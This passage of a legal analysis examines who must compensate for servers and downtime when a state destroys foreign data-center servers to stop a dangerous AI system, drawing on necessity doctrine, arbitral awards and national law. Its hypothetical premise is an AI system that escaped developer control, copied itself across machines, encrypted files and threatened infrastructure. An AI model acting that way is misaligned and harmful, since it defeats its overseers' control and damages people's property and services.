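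*LG&E* may nevertheless help A less than it seems to, because the tribunal relied mainly on an emergency clause in a treaty. Such a clause can take a measure outside the treaty's protection, so that there is no breach to excuse. In 2010 the annulment committee in *Sempra* distinguished this from the customary plea of necessity. It thought that no compensation was due under the treaty clause, but that the customary plea did not rule compensation out. A has no emergency clause with B, so it would be relying on the customary plea alone.

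Two later awards do not clearly support either side. In *South American Silver v. Bolivia* (2018), Bolivia had taken over an investor's property and pleaded necessity, though it offered to pay. The tribunal wrote that the plea does not preclude compensation for the damage caused. This could mean that a state must pay even when its plea succeeds, or it could just restate Article 27(b). The case was also about expropriation, where the state has to pay anyway. In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), the tribunal accepted Argentina's plea, but it awarded no damages mainly because the investors were responsible for their investment's failure. Both sides had argued about compensation under necessity, but the tribunal did not address the point.

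No tribunal in these cases accepted the plea of necessity and then ordered the state to pay for the losses that the plea covered, so B would be asking for the first such order.

### What governments have said

Paddeu looked for evidence of a customary duty in governments' comments on the Commission's drafts and in their arguments before courts and tribunals. She found that just over a dozen of nearly 200 states had expressed a view.

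| Position on paying after a successful plea of necessity | States |
|---|---|
| Accepted that a duty could arise | Germany, Russia, United Kingdom |
| Acknowledged a duty before the ICJ | Hungary, Slovakia |
| Endorsed the Commission's clause in general terms | Denmark (for the Nordic countries), Netherlands, Poland |
| Did not reject a duty, but wanted a more specific clause | Austria |
| Rejected a duty | France, Chile, Argentina, Zimbabwe |
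| Unclear | Bolivia |

The states in the first row accepted less than B requires. They agreed that a duty could arise, not that it always does, and Russia gave its support on the assumption that necessity removes responsibility without making the act lawful. The general endorsements help B even less, because a government can support a clause that leaves a question open without having an answer to it. The Netherlands went a little further by proposing to limit the clause to force majeure, distress and necessity, which suggests it thought payment made sense in those cases.

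France rejected payment after any successful defence, and Chile rejected it specifically for necessity in 1980. Austria worried that a vague clause on compensation might weaken the defences themselves. That concern is reasonable, because a defence is of little use to a state that still has to pay the same amount.

Arguments made in litigation need to be read with the litigants' interests in mind. Argentina and Zimbabwe were defending themselves against claims for money. Hungary accepted the duty to compensate several times in oral argument, telling the court that necessity avoids responsibility "though not the requirement to make appropriate compensation". That concession was expensive, but it probably made Hungary's plea of necessity look more reasonable. Slovakia, which stood to receive the money, agreed that fairness and common sense required payment, but warned that states should not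 be able to buy their way out of their obligations. A host state might well share that worry, because an acting state with a large budget could treat compensation as the price of a takedown.

France and Germany both accept that necessity can apply to cyber operations, but they have taken different positions on payment. If Germany took down servers abroad, its earlier comments would make it awkward to deny that a duty to pay could exist. France could deny such a duty without departing from its record. Paddeu's survey contains no view from Japan, which may soon be disabling foreign servers. In 1980 Tsuruoka, a Japanese member of the Commission, spoke in support of payment, but members sit as individuals, so his view did not commit Japan.

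### What the older cases show about payment

The CMS tribunal and scholars have cited older cases as precedents for a duty to pay. In several of these cases a private owner received compensation, or an arbitrator thought the owner should, but necessity was rarely the reason, which makes the cases harder for B to rely on.

In 1795 the British navy seized the *Neptune*, an American ship carrying rice and other goods to Bordeaux. A British court ordered the cargo sold to the government at its invoice price plus 10%, but the owner demanded the price it would have fetched in Bordeaux. Britain argued, among other things, that it had been facing a famine. In 1797 a five-member commission set up under the Jay Treaty between the two countries rejected the famine argument on the facts. One commissioner, Pinkney, added that even if Britain could force neutral traders to sell, it couldn't force them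 to accept worse terms than they would have got elsewhere. None of the others adopted this view, and the treaty allowed the commission to apply "justice, equity and the law of nations", so it is hard to tell how much of his reasoning was law.

*Orr and Laubenheimer* (1900) contains much broader language. A Nicaraguan general seized two tugboats from American banana traders in 1894 to move troops during an insurrection. The arbitrator wrote that in an emergency a government may use any private property it finds, but must pay full compensation afterwards. He added that the owners must do what they can to limit their losses. However, Nicaragua had already agreed not to contest its liability, so the arbitrator only had to set the amount. Paddeu adds that the duty, if it had a legal basis at all, came from the right of angary, under which a state engaged in hostilities may use neutral property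 if it fully indemnifies the owner.

B's best quotation probably comes from the *Company General of the Orinoco* case (1905). Venezuela had cancelled a French company's concession because Colombia claimed much of the territory and threatened force, and because local people were revolting against the company's monopoly. The umpire, Plumley, held that Venezuela's duty of self-preservation outweighed the contract, and that the state had "substituted therefor the duty of compensation". But his mandate allowed him to consider equity and good conscience, and he seems to have relied on them. Paddeu thinks the award is best understood as treating the cancellation as an ordinary expropriation, for which Venezuela would have had to pay anyway.

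A League of Nations commission dealt with a similar problem in 1926, after Greece had housed Greek refugees from Turkey in the homes of its Bulgarian minority. By then it was too late to move the refugees out, and the commission thought it just for the former owners to receive the value of their property. It referred to force majeure, not necessity, and it's not clear that it was applying law. Here too, expropriation would explain the payment.

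The governments in most of these cases gained something they could use, such as food, boats or housing. A gains safety from wrecking 500 servers, but it does not acquire a data center. The older cases would be more relevant if A had seized working machines and used them itself. The parties in those cases had also usually agreed beforehand that the decision-maker could consider fairness. That may be the most useful lesson for B, which would have a better chance of payment by persuading A to make a similar agreement than by relying on Article 27(b).

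The *Caroline* incident is a closer match, because Britain crossed a border and destroyed private property to stop a threat. The United States demanded redress, including about $5,000 for the ship, and Britain paid nothing. In his first letter, Lord Ashburton wrote that compensation "might perhaps have been admitted" if the ship's owner had been using it innocently to carry passengers, but that the ship was really part of the rebels' equipment. He later withdrew the letter and left the paragraph on compensation out of the final version.

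The innocent owner in Ashburton's deleted paragraph resembles an operator who did not know that a dangerous AI system was running on its machines. But "might perhaps" is weak language, and Britain left it out of the letter that settled the dispute. Lawyers also disagree about whether the *Caroline* was a case of necessity or self-defence. The EDF annulment committee cited the correspondence, but the letters support only the claim that necessity is temporary, not a duty to pay.

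*Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* is the only one of these cases in which a state clearly pleaded necessity in its modern form and accepted that it would have to pay. The ICJ only recorded that concession, so B can cite it as evidence of what one state believed, but not as a ruling.

### Does custom require payment?

Paddeu concludes that there is no duty to pay. She argues that state practice is scarce and inconsistent, that the precedents are better explained on other grounds, and that the tribunals that announced a duty never looked for evidence that states accept one. She adds that if states have expressed any legal conviction on the subject, it is that no duty exists.

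Her main conclusion seems right, but that last point is too strong. Only four of the governments she lists rejected the duty, and two of those were defendants at the time. More were open to it, though often in vague terms. The evidence shows that no rule has become established, but it doesn't quite show that states believe there is no rule.

According to Paddeu, the scholars who also disagree with her main conclusion include Bücheler, and Reinisch and Binder. Arguments for their view usually rely on the Commission's work and the case law. These sources offer some support. Both Ago and Crawford favoured payment, the commentary refers to a "proper condition", and the umpire in *Orinoco* reasoned in terms of a peril that outweighed an obligation. However, the Commission had the chance to write a duty to pay into Article 27 and decided against it. Its members' sympathy for the idea is evidence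 of what experienced lawyers thought fair, but customary law depends on what states do and accept.

A better reply, which Paddeu partly concedes, is that states have few opportunities to develop practice on such an exceptional defence. It would be unreasonable to demand hundreds of examples, and a few might be enough if they were consistent, but at the moment they are not.

Ripinsky's position is less favourable to B than those of Bücheler or Reinisch and Binder, but B can still use it. Paddeu counts him among those who think payment would be fair. In a 2008 book that Oyarzábal cites, Ripinsky and Williams concluded that custom gives no determinate answer to the question. On Paddeu's view, B and the owners of the servers bear the loss. If the law is instead indeterminate, a tribunal might feel freer to choose, and could reasonably consider how innocent B was and how much A benefited.

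B might also invoke a general principle of law, a source of international law separate from custom. Paddeu's study concentrates on custom and does not rule this out. In *Intervención de Chile*, a speech to the UN General Assembly's legal committee, Troncoso Repetto (2025) endorsed a two-stage test for taking such a principle from national law. The principle must exist across the world's main legal systems and be capable of applying between states. He gave compulsory jurisdiction as an example of something that national systems share but international law does not.

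B can draw on some national law. The German Civil Code allows a person to damage someone else's property to avert a much greater danger, but gives the owner a claim for the loss. American law has traditionally let public officials destroy property to stop a fire or similar public danger without paying for it. A government takedown looks more like the second situation. B would need a proper comparative study to claim that the main legal systems agree, and the CMS tribunal did not attempt one.

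A's advisers can therefore tell their government that no established rule obliges it to pay for the 500 servers or the first 20 days. They should also warn it that a tribunal might disagree, and that a flat refusal could make the tribunal less sympathetic to A's plea. A could reduce that risk by offering to pay without admitting any legal duty. It should put this reservation in writing, because otherwise B, or the next host state, may cite the payment as evidence that A believed it was legally required to pay.

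### The Commission's new work on compensation

The International Law Commission has returned to the subject of compensation, but its new project is about wrongful acts, as its title suggests, so the loss from a lawful takedown would fall outside it. The Commission's guide to the project, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (2026), explains that the Commission took up the topic in May 2025 and appointed Mārtiņš Paparinskis as Special Rapporteur. His first report examined Article 36, which a 2024 United Nations outline of the topic had described as a general principle without detailed criteria.

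In October 2025, Troncoso Repetto repeated Chile's request that the Commission also consider Article 27(b), and specify when compensation is due and whether it differs from compensation under Article 36. If the two are the same, B in the invented case could claim the profits its operator lost during the first 20 days as well as the value of the hardware. But "material loss", the term in Article 27(b), may well be narrower than that.

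In 1980 Chile rejected an obligation to compensate in cases of necessity, but it later described Article 27(b) as concerning the "obligation" to compensate even where a defence applies. This is only one phrase in a speech about the Commission's agenda, so it is weak evidence of a new position, but Chile at least no longer seems to regard the question as closed.

Three members of the Commission backed the request in July 2026, Galindo and Reinisch on 9 July and Oyarzábal on 10 July. Oyarzábal argued that the Commission had left payment to agreement because it was thinking of disputes between states. An investor cannot rely on such an agreement, so tribunals have had to decide the question, and they have reached different answers. He wanted the Commission to clarify when the duty arises and what standard applies. A dispute over a takedown is between states, so leaving payment to agreement suits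 it better. But if A refuses to agree, B could be worse off than an investor, because there may be no tribunal to decide the matter.

He also urged caution about building general rules on investment awards, which vary a great deal. He supported Paparinskis's proposal for a safeguard against crippling compensation and suggested that the Commission consider whether a state's legitimate public purpose should affect the amount. If the Commission applied this to Article 27(b), A could argue that it was protecting the public from a dangerous AI system and should pay less than the full loss. B could answer that A has already benefited from that argument, since its purpose made the takedown lawful.

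The people involved have disagreed before. Reinisch is among the scholars who have argued that the duty exists. Paddeu, citing a 2013 article, lists Paparinskis among those who doubted it. If the Commission takes up Article 27(b), it is therefore unlikely to start from an agreed position.

Paparinskis summed up the Commission's debate on 14 July 2026, and the published chronology of the session records no decision to extend the topic to Article 27(b) (International Law Commission, 2026). Elections in 2027 may change the Commission's membership before it gets far with the project. Oyarzábal favours principles, guidelines or conclusions as the final product, and these would not bind states by themselves.

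Governments can next comment from 26 to 28 October 2026, when they are due to debate the Commission's work, according to the Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). With so few views on record, even five or six clear statements about payment after a successful plea of necessity would noticeably change the evidence of custom.

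## What is owed when the plea fails or covers only part of the takedown

If A's plea of necessity fails, B no longer needs Article 27(b). The takedown is then an ordinary breach of B's sovereignty, and A owes full reparation for the injury. The law here is much firmer. The ICJ has called the right to compensation for a wrongful act "a well-established rule of international law". Its predecessor had already held in *Factory at Chorzów* (1928) that reparation must, as far as possible, wipe out the consequences of the act. The International Law Commission added that this duty arises automatically from the breach, so A owes reparation even if B doesn't demand it.

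A's advisers should plan for this outcome, because courts rarely accept the plea. Lahmann (2023) found in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* that most of the pleas international courts and tribunals have examined failed the "only way" requirement. B could also attack the defence itself. In *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, Sloane doubts that Article 25 records existing custom. He points out that the ICJ cited only the Commission's draft as authority for the defence, and that the Commission then relied on the ICJ. The criticism is fair, but a tribunal would probably not act on it now, since courts keep treating the defence as custom.

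### What full reparation includes

Restitution comes first. A must return any machines it seized, and if it erased the storage but kept forensic copies, it should use them to give customers their data back. The International Law Commission explained that legal or practical difficulties do not make restitution impossible. Under Article 32, A also cannot rely on its own law to avoid restitution, so a secrecy rule that stops its cyber agency from releasing the copies does not excuse it. Restitution is impossible, however, for a server that has been destroyed. B can also usually choose money instead of restitution, and may do so if it doesn't trust machines that a foreign cyber agency has handled.

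Compensation covers the damage that restitution doesn't repair. Under Article 36, it extends to any financially assessable damage, including lost profits if B can prove them. In the invented case, that means the 500 servers, any unrecoverable data, the income that the operator and its customers lost, and what they reasonably spent to limit the damage, such as renting machines elsewhere. An operator with signed contracts can prove lost profits more easily than one that has just opened.

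B can claim for its own losses as well as those of its nationals, but it must bear some costs of government itself. When Guinea wrongfully arrested the *Saiga*, a ship registered in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea awarded compensation for repairs, lost charter income and the detention of the crew. It refused compensation for the time that Saint Vincent's officials had spent on the matter, because this was part of a flag state's normal work. B probably could not recover the cost of its officials' time either.

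A also doesn't owe compensation for losses that are too remote. The International Law Commission found no single test for remoteness, but mentioned directness, foreseeability, proximity and whether the state caused the harm deliberately. A knew it was shutting down a data center, so it could foresee the customers' downtime. A shop that lost sales because its delivery company used one of those customers' booking systems has a much weaker claim.

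A cannot reduce what it owes by blaming whoever built the AI system. In the *Corfu Channel* case, another state had laid the mines that damaged British warships, but Albania had to pay for all the damage because it had failed to warn of the danger. A can exclude damage that it proves the AI system did by itself, such as files encrypted before the takedown. If nobody can separate that damage from the damage caused by the takedown, A may have to pay for both. In the *Zafiro* case, the crew of an American ship had done a substantial part of the damage to British property, and unknown wrongdoers had done the rest. The tribunal held the United States liable for all of it but refused to add interest.

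Satisfaction addresses the affront to B's sovereignty rather than B's financial loss. A might acknowledge the breach, apologize or hold an inquiry, but B cannot use satisfaction to punish or humiliate A. The *Corfu Channel* case is again a close parallel. After the explosions, the British navy swept for mines, and the ICJ declared that the operation had violated Albania's sovereignty. Albania asked for and received only this declaration as satisfaction.

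Under Article 38, A owes interest only when reparation would otherwise be incomplete, and the interest runs from the date A should have paid. Tribunals have generally refused compound interest. B cannot claim both interest on a server's value and the profits the server would have earned over the same period.

### When the defence covers only part of the takedown

If a call to B's government would have got the servers switched off in time, the plea fails completely. A is then certain to owe reparation for every loss, including the first 20 days of downtime, whereas its duty under Article 27(b) was uncertain. A could still argue that some of that downtime would have happened anyway, because B would have had to keep the machines off for a while.

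A tribunal may also accept that A had to act but find that A did too much or continued for too long. A's lawyers then have to divide the losses.

The unexcused days after day 20 are the easiest part to separate. For those days, A owes the lost income and the extra cost of running services elsewhere.

Some losses are harder to date. If a customer cancels its contract on day 25, A will say that the 20 excused days had already driven the customer away. B will reply that the customer would have stayed if the servers had come back on day 21. The contract may settle this, for example if it allowed cancellation only after 21 days offline. If it doesn't, B can cite *Zafiro* and argue that A must separate the causes or pay for the whole loss. That would go beyond the precedent, because in *Zafiro* the other cause was someone else's conduct, not an excused act of the same state.

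Suppose that 150 of the 500 ruined servers turn out never to have hosted the AI system. The defence may still cover them, because a tribunal should judge A on the evidence reasonably available at the time. Lahmann warns that judges can easily rely on hindsight. He proposes giving a state the benefit of the doubt if it followed a prepared emergency plan that escalated gradually from milder to more intrusive measures, even if later analysis shows that a milder measure would have worked. Such a plan would normally include notifying the host state.

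This proposal seems sensible, though it is not settled law. A would keep its defence for the 150 servers if they shared storage with the affected machines and A had no time to check them, but would lose it if A had a network map showing they were isolated. In that case, B could claim reparation for the hardware, data and downtime of those 150 servers, while losses from the other 350 would still fall under Article 27(b).

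Suppose A destroyed the 500 servers when disconnecting them would have contained the AI system. A had no excuse for destroying them, so it owes full reparation for the hardware and the data. But a lawful disconnection would also have kept the servers offline until day 20. Under the *Chorzów* test, a tribunal asks what situation would probably have existed without the wrongful act. If only the destruction was wrongful, A can argue that Article 27(b) still governs the first 20 days of downtime. Reparation for downtime would then run from day 21 until the operator could reasonably have replaced the servers.

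B will reply that A never carried out the lawful disconnection and should not benefit from an option it rejected. A seems to have the slightly better argument, because the Commission excluded conduct "going beyond" what is necessary and did not say that a state forfeits the whole defence by doing too much. But if a single command both disconnected and destroyed the servers, a tribunal may find that the command was not the only way to avert the danger and reject the plea for everything the command did.

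### When A helped to cause the danger

Under Article 25(2)(b), A loses the plea toward both B and C if it contributed substantially to the emergency, even if the takedown was the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A then owes full reparation for the entire takedown, even if others contributed more. The rule could matter a great deal for AI, because the states best able to disable servers abroad are probably also those whose companies build the most powerful systems.

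A tribunal could attribute a company's conduct to A if A's government had instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. Otherwise B has to rely on what A's own officials did or failed to do. Omissions count, since the ICJ rejected Hungary's plea in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* partly because Hungary had helped "by act or omission" to bring about the situation.

The International Law Commission gave no way to measure whether a contribution is substantial, but it made the rule stricter than the matching rules for force majeure and distress because it wanted to confine necessity more narrowly. A state loses those other defences if the situation is due to its conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, whereas it loses necessity if it has simply "contributed" to the situation.

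Lawyers disagree about whether A must also have been at fault. Paddeu and Waibel, whose view Lahmann reports, would require some fault, such as negligence. Earlier drafts of the Articles mentioned fault, but the Commission did not mention it in its final commentary. Investment tribunals have reached different answers. Without a fault requirement, A might lose its defence because it supported a laboratory that took every reasonable precaution and still lost control of a system.

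The nearest existing debate is about poor cybersecurity. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a handbook on cyber operations by an international group of experts, says that merely failing to protect one's own infrastructure does not bar the plea. Lahmann finds the reasons for this unclear. He thinks such failures should count as at least one factor, since governments have repeatedly agreed that they should protect critical infrastructure. Even the *Tallinn Manual* view may not help A much, because a state that lets a company release a dangerous AI system helps to create the danger, while a state with weak cybersecurity leaves itself exposed to someone else's attack.

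B's case would be stronger if A had a legal duty to regulate the company. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They derive it from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and possibly irreversible harm. Their argument is ambitious because lawyers still dispute the exact content of that principle. It is also about extinction, so it may not cover a system that threatens only A's electricity grid. And B would owe the same duty, which could be awkward if B had ignored what was running in its own data centers.

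Without a precedent to follow, a tribunal would probably reach results like these:

- A loses the plea if its government directed the work that led to the loss of control.
- A probably loses it if its regulators received specific warnings about this system and let the company continue.
- A probably keeps it if the company secretly broke rules that A seriously enforced.
- A probably keeps it if the company published a model that seemed safe at the time and somebody in B later turned it into a dangerous system.

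### When B or the operator contributed to the loss

If the victim contributed to its own injury, that only reduces the amount owed. Article 39 requires a tribunal to take account of wilful or negligent conduct that contributed to the injury, whether by the injured state or by the person or company for which it claims. The International Law Commission described this negligence as a lack of due care for one's own property or rights. The negligence need not be gross, but its effect on the amount depends on how much it contributed to the damage.

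B's failure to act on a warning should count against it if the warning identified the data center and the danger, B had the time and means to act, and action would have prevented or limited the loss. A vague warning, or one that arrived an hour before the takedown, would not be enough. Governments already have a rough standard for this. Lahmann cites a 2021 report by a UN group of governmental experts, which recommends that an affected state notify the state where harmful cyber activity originates, and that the notified state acknowledge the notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether someone has committed an internationally wrongful act. The recommendation is voluntary, but B would look careless if it ignored such a notice.

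Article 39 may help A less often than it expects. If A never contacted B, it can't argue that B ignored a warning. If A warned B and B refused to act, A has a much better argument that the takedown was the only way, so it may not need Article 39 to reduce what it owes. The reduction matters most when B ignored a warning but the plea fails for another reason, such as A having contributed to the danger. If A destroyed servers that it could have disconnected, any reduction for the hardware should be small, because B's inaction explains why A acted but doesn't explain the destruction.

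The reduction can also differ between claimants. An operator that noticed the AI system and kept quiet to protect its business should recover less than a customer that knew nothing. The wording of Article 39 might allow A to reduce that customer's compensation because of B's negligence, since B is the injured state bringing the claim. That would be harsh, because the customer could not make its government act. C is not responsible for B's inaction, but if C's health agency kept no copy of vital records, A could argue that this was negligent too.

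Claimants must also act reasonably after the takedown. If the operator could restart its servers on day 31 but leaves them off until day 45 to increase its claim, A owes nothing for the extra two weeks.

### Consent, countermeasures and the Security Council

Article 27 applies to all the defences in the Articles on State Responsibility, so it also leaves open whether A must pay when it relies on consent or countermeasures. If B consents, it can make payment a condition, and A then owes what it promised. If the agreement doesn't mention payment, B will struggle to claim for losses that it knowingly accepted. If B allowed A only to disconnect the servers and A wrecked them, the consent doesn't cover the damage, and A owes full reparation for it.

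A countermeasure requires an earlier wrongful act by B, such as breaching a duty to stop harmful activity it knew about. A then has little reason to compensate B for a loss B's own breach provoked. The Dutch proposal to narrow Article 27(b) would have removed the question of compensation here. But A must choose countermeasures that, as far as possible, allow it to resume performing its obligations later, so wrecking servers is hard to defend. A also cannot use a countermeasure against B as a defence against C.

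If the UN Security Council validly authorized the takedown, payment would depend mainly on its resolution, because the Articles do not affect the UN Charter. In 1991 the Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for direct loss from its invasion of Kuwait, but that invasion was unlawful. For a lawful takedown, the Council could create a fund or not provide for payment at all. Under Article 50 of the Charter, a state that faces special economic problems because of Council measures against another state may consult the Council about a solution. C might get a hearing this way, but Article 50 gives it no right to payment.

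### Which losses A must make good

In the table, "open" means the loss falls under Article 27(b), so A may owe nothing. "Reparation" means A owes full reparation, with interest where necessary, minus any reduction for the claimant's negligence.

| Outcome | Ruined hardware and lost data | Downtime during the danger | Downtime after the danger | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plea succeeds and A ends its measures on time | Open | Open | Open for ruined servers awaiting replacement | None |
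| Plea succeeds but A's measures overrun | Open | Open | Reparation for working servers still offline; open for ruined ones | For the overrun |
| A should have known that some servers were clean | Reparation for the clean servers; open for the rest | Reparation for the clean servers; open for the rest | Reparation for the clean servers | For the excess |
| Disconnection would have been enough | Reparation | Disputed, probably open | Reparation until the operator could reasonably replace the servers | For the destruction |
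| Plea fails completely, for example because A contributed to the danger | Reparation | Reparation | Reparation | For the whole takedown |
| B consented | As agreed; reparation if A went further | As agreed; reparation if A went further | As agreed; reparation if A went further | Only if A went further |
| Lawful countermeasure against B | Open toward B, if A could lawfully destroy anything; reparation toward C if A breached a duty to it | Open toward B; reparation toward C if A breached a duty to it | Reparation if A continued without justification | Only for a breach |
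| Security Council authorization | Depends on the resolution | Depends on the resolution | Depends on the resolution; reparation if A exceeded it | Only if A exceeded the resolution |

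## Who should bear the loss

If A's plea succeeds, no one has a clear duty to pay for the 500 ruined servers or the first 20 days of downtime. A and B can still agree on a payment, but they have to decide who should make it. The victims could bear the loss, or the money could come from A, from B, from all the states the takedown protected, or from the company that developed the AI system. The arguments for each option come mostly from national law, philosophy and economics. They don't bind either government, but negotiators can use them.

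### Leaving the loss with the victims

If A and B can't agree, the operator and its customers bear the loss by default. Paddeu notes that this is the normal result when nobody has done anything wrong. There is also a practical case for it. Customers know which data they most need to keep and can store copies elsewhere. The operator makes money by running other people's programs, so it arguably accepts some risk that one of them will be dangerous.

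Leaving the loss with the operators would make a few firms pay for the safety of millions of people. It could also make the danger worse. If telling the authorities about a strange AI system may lead to the destruction of its servers without compensation, an operator has a reason to keep quiet and try to deal with the system alone. Governments often compensate farmers for animals slaughtered to contain a disease, partly to encourage early reporting. Compensating operators would probably encourage it too, and an early report might make a takedown unnecessary.

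### The ship and the dock

The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) gave the best-known argument for making A pay in *Vincent v. Lake Erie*. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave, and no tug could come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing each rope as it broke or wore through, and the waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock. The dock's owners claimed $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

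The court thought the crew had shown good judgment, but it still made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The court added that even if a crew were justified in taking a valuable cable from the dock to moor the ship, the cable's owner could recover its value.

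Like the shipowner, A acted reasonably but chose to protect itself by damaging someone else's property. Two judges dissented in *Vincent*, reasoning that the damage was an inevitable accident and that someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships takes the risk of storms. This objection has less force in a takedown, because the operator had contracts with its customers but none with A.

*Vincent* supports payment for ruined servers better than payment for downtime. Sykes, in *Economic "Necessity" in International Law*, doubts that a shipowner who shelters at a dock without damaging it would owe rent. He thinks charging no rent makes economic sense if the dock's owner loses nothing from the temporary use. Idle servers usually cost somebody money, so his reasoning is consistent with paying for downtime when a claimant can prove it lost money.

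### Occupied servers and their neighbours

The Minnesota court distinguished *Vincent* from cases where the claimant's own property is the danger. German law has separate rules for the two situations. Under section 904 of the Civil Code, an owner must tolerate interference with their property if it is necessary to avert a present danger that threatens far greater harm, but can then claim compensation. *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition* (Messner-Kreuzbauer, 2024) explains that this claim does not depend on anyone's fault. Its examples of permitted acts include ships' crews who destroyed sea cables to save their vessels, and Austrian guards who threw a mail bomb into an empty restaurant next door.

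Section 228 covers property that is itself the source of the danger. In the translation by Germany's Federal Ministry of Justice, a person may damage or destroy such property to avert the danger if there is no milder way to do so and the harm is not excessive compared with the danger. That person owes damages only if they were at fault for the danger.

Suppose again that 150 of the 500 ruined servers never hosted the AI system. Section 904 fits those 150 servers, worth $30 million, because A ruined them to deal with a danger that came from other machines. It would also naturally fit any of the 1,500 idle servers that the system never reached. Section 228 fits the 350 occupied servers, worth $70 million, and would leave that loss with the operator unless A was at fault for the danger. The operator's ignorance makes no difference, because section 228 depends on where the danger came from, not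 on whether the owner was to blame.

The operator could reply that the danger came from the AI system, and that the server only hosted it. Unlike a bomb, a server is harmless once wiped. This argument is reasonable, but it is strongest where A could have wiped the server, and in that case A didn't need to destroy it and can't rely on section 228 anyway. If A could remove the system only by destroying the server, it is hard to separate the system from the server.

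Section 904 is the better model for customers' data, such as the health agency's records, which did not threaten anyone even if they shared a disk with something that did. The German code defines things as physical objects, so neither section strictly covers data, but negotiators can adopt the principle without that limit.

The main weakness of the German approach is that it treats equally innocent owners differently. If two operators shared the building, one might recover the full value of its servers and the other nothing, just because of where the AI system copied itself. A and B could reduce this disparity by paying in full for the neighbouring servers and half for the occupied ones, for a total of $65 million. Messner-Kreuzbauer notes that Swiss and Austrian law already allow courts to reduce compensation in some cases of necessity.

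### When a government destroys property

A would prefer the American rules on emergencies, which are more generous to governments. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, including property it confiscates in an emergency. But courts have repeatedly held that the government owes nothing for property it destroys to deal with an emergency. Lee (2015) calls this difference a puzzle in *Emergency Takings*.

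Under the American distinction, A would have to pay for servers it seized but not for servers it wrecked, which gives A a reason to wreck them. Paddeu quotes a 1998 investment treaty between Germany and Brunei that contains a similar distinction. It compensates investors for property that the authorities requisition in a national crisis, but not for destruction that the situation required. A could cite this treaty to show that at least two governments have accepted the distinction. The treaty is still a bad model for servers, because it penalizes seizure, the less harmful measure.

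Some of the American cases concern a narrower question, whether the official who destroyed the property is personally liable. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief magistrate, Geary, blew up Surocco's house to create a firebreak. Surocco said that he could otherwise have saved more of his belongings. According to Justia's *Surocco v. Geary*, the court had to decide only whether someone who does this in good faith is "personally liable", and Casebriefs records that Geary won. Officials might well hesitate to fight a fire if they could lose their own savings. This is a good reason to protect Geary, but it doesn't explain why the city he saved should pay nothing. French administrative law, by contrast, starts from the idea that one citizen should not bear alone the loss from an act done for everybody's benefit.

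### Whether a lawful act can leave a debt

A's best argument of principle is that it makes little sense to permit an act and then charge for it. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius considered this argument in 1625. He thought that people originally had a common right to use the things of the earth, and that this right returns in extreme need. Someone in such need may therefore take another person's property if there is no other way to meet the need and the owner is not in equal need, but must restore it when possible. Grotius acknowledged the objection that nobody owes anything for exercising a right, but answered that this right had always come with a duty to make restitution.

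Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist writing in 1672, objected to Grotius's theory. If the person in need was exercising their own right, he saw no good reason why they should have to give anything back. He also complained that the theory would help people who had become poor through laziness. He argued instead that owners have a moral duty to help others, which the person in need can enforce when the need is extreme. On this view, the operator may have to accept the takedown but may still be owed compensation.

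Messner-Kreuzbauer offers a more modern version of Grotius's answer. He treats ownership as a general protection that can support several rights, including a right to keep others out and a right to damages. Necessity can remove the first right and leave the second intact. This explains how A could owe money without having done anything wrong, although it doesn't show that international law has adopted such a rule.

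The American scholar Stephen Sugarman disagrees with the result in cases like *Vincent*. In an email discussion (Klar and Sugarman, 2006), he described a captain who ties up at a stranger's dock in a storm and a starving person who breaks into a mountain cabin during a snowstorm. The law allows both to enter and does not hold them liable for the entry itself. In an article published shortly before, Sugarman argued that people who help themselves in an emergency should not be strictly liable (liable without fault) for the damage they do either. Several other scholars wrote about the problem in the same journal issue as that article, including Geistfeld in *Necessity and the Logic of Strict Liability* (2005).

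Sugarman's position is easiest to accept when applied to someone in sudden danger who has no time to think and perhaps no money. It is less persuasive when applied to a government with legal advisers, a budget and a prepared plan. It would still help A if A had only minutes to respond to the AI system.

### How payment affects the decision to act

Sykes defends the rule in *Vincent* on economic grounds. Shipowners who must pay for damaged docks have a reason to be careful about sailing in bad weather and, once a storm has started, to consider whether the ship is worth more than the dock. A duty to pay would similarly encourage A to supervise its own AI developers and to choose the least destructive takedown.

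A legal system could instead make A pay only if it behaved unreasonably. Article 25 already works roughly like this, because A loses its defence if it contributed to the danger or had another way to meet it. But a tribunal then has to work out whether A's choices were reasonable, and Sykes warns that the necessary information may be expensive or impossible to obtain. This is likely to be a serious problem after a takedown, because much of the evidence may be secret and the AI system may no longer exist.

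The main argument against a duty to pay is that it may delay action that protects other people. In the *Ottawa Law Review*, Sussmann repeats a story that the Lord Mayor of London failed to stop the Great Fire of 1666 because he feared liability for demolishing houses in its path. The story comes from a Pennsylvania judge writing in 1788, so it is poor evidence of what the mayor thought. But the concern is reasonable, and Sykes makes the same point about fire departments. Someone who bears the whole cost of an act but receives only part of the benefit will sometimes fail to act when they should.

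An example shows both effects. Suppose a takedown ruins $100 million of servers and removes the danger completely, and A cares only about its own money. In one case the AI system threatens only A, and in the other it threatens ten states equally.

| | Only A is at risk | Ten states are at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without a takedown | $60 million | $50 million each, $500 million in total |
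| Overall effect of a takedown | Loss of $40 million | Gain of $400 million |
| If A pays nothing | A acts | A acts |
| If A pays for all the servers | A does not act | A does not act |
| If states pay in proportion to the harm they avoid | A would pay $100 million and does not act | Each pays $10 million and A acts |

If the state carrying out the takedown pays nothing for the damage, it goes ahead when it is the only state at risk and the takedown does more harm than good. If it pays for all the damage, it refuses to carry out a very valuable takedown when ten states are at risk. Only charging every state that benefits leads to the right decision in both situations, which is the best argument for that rule.

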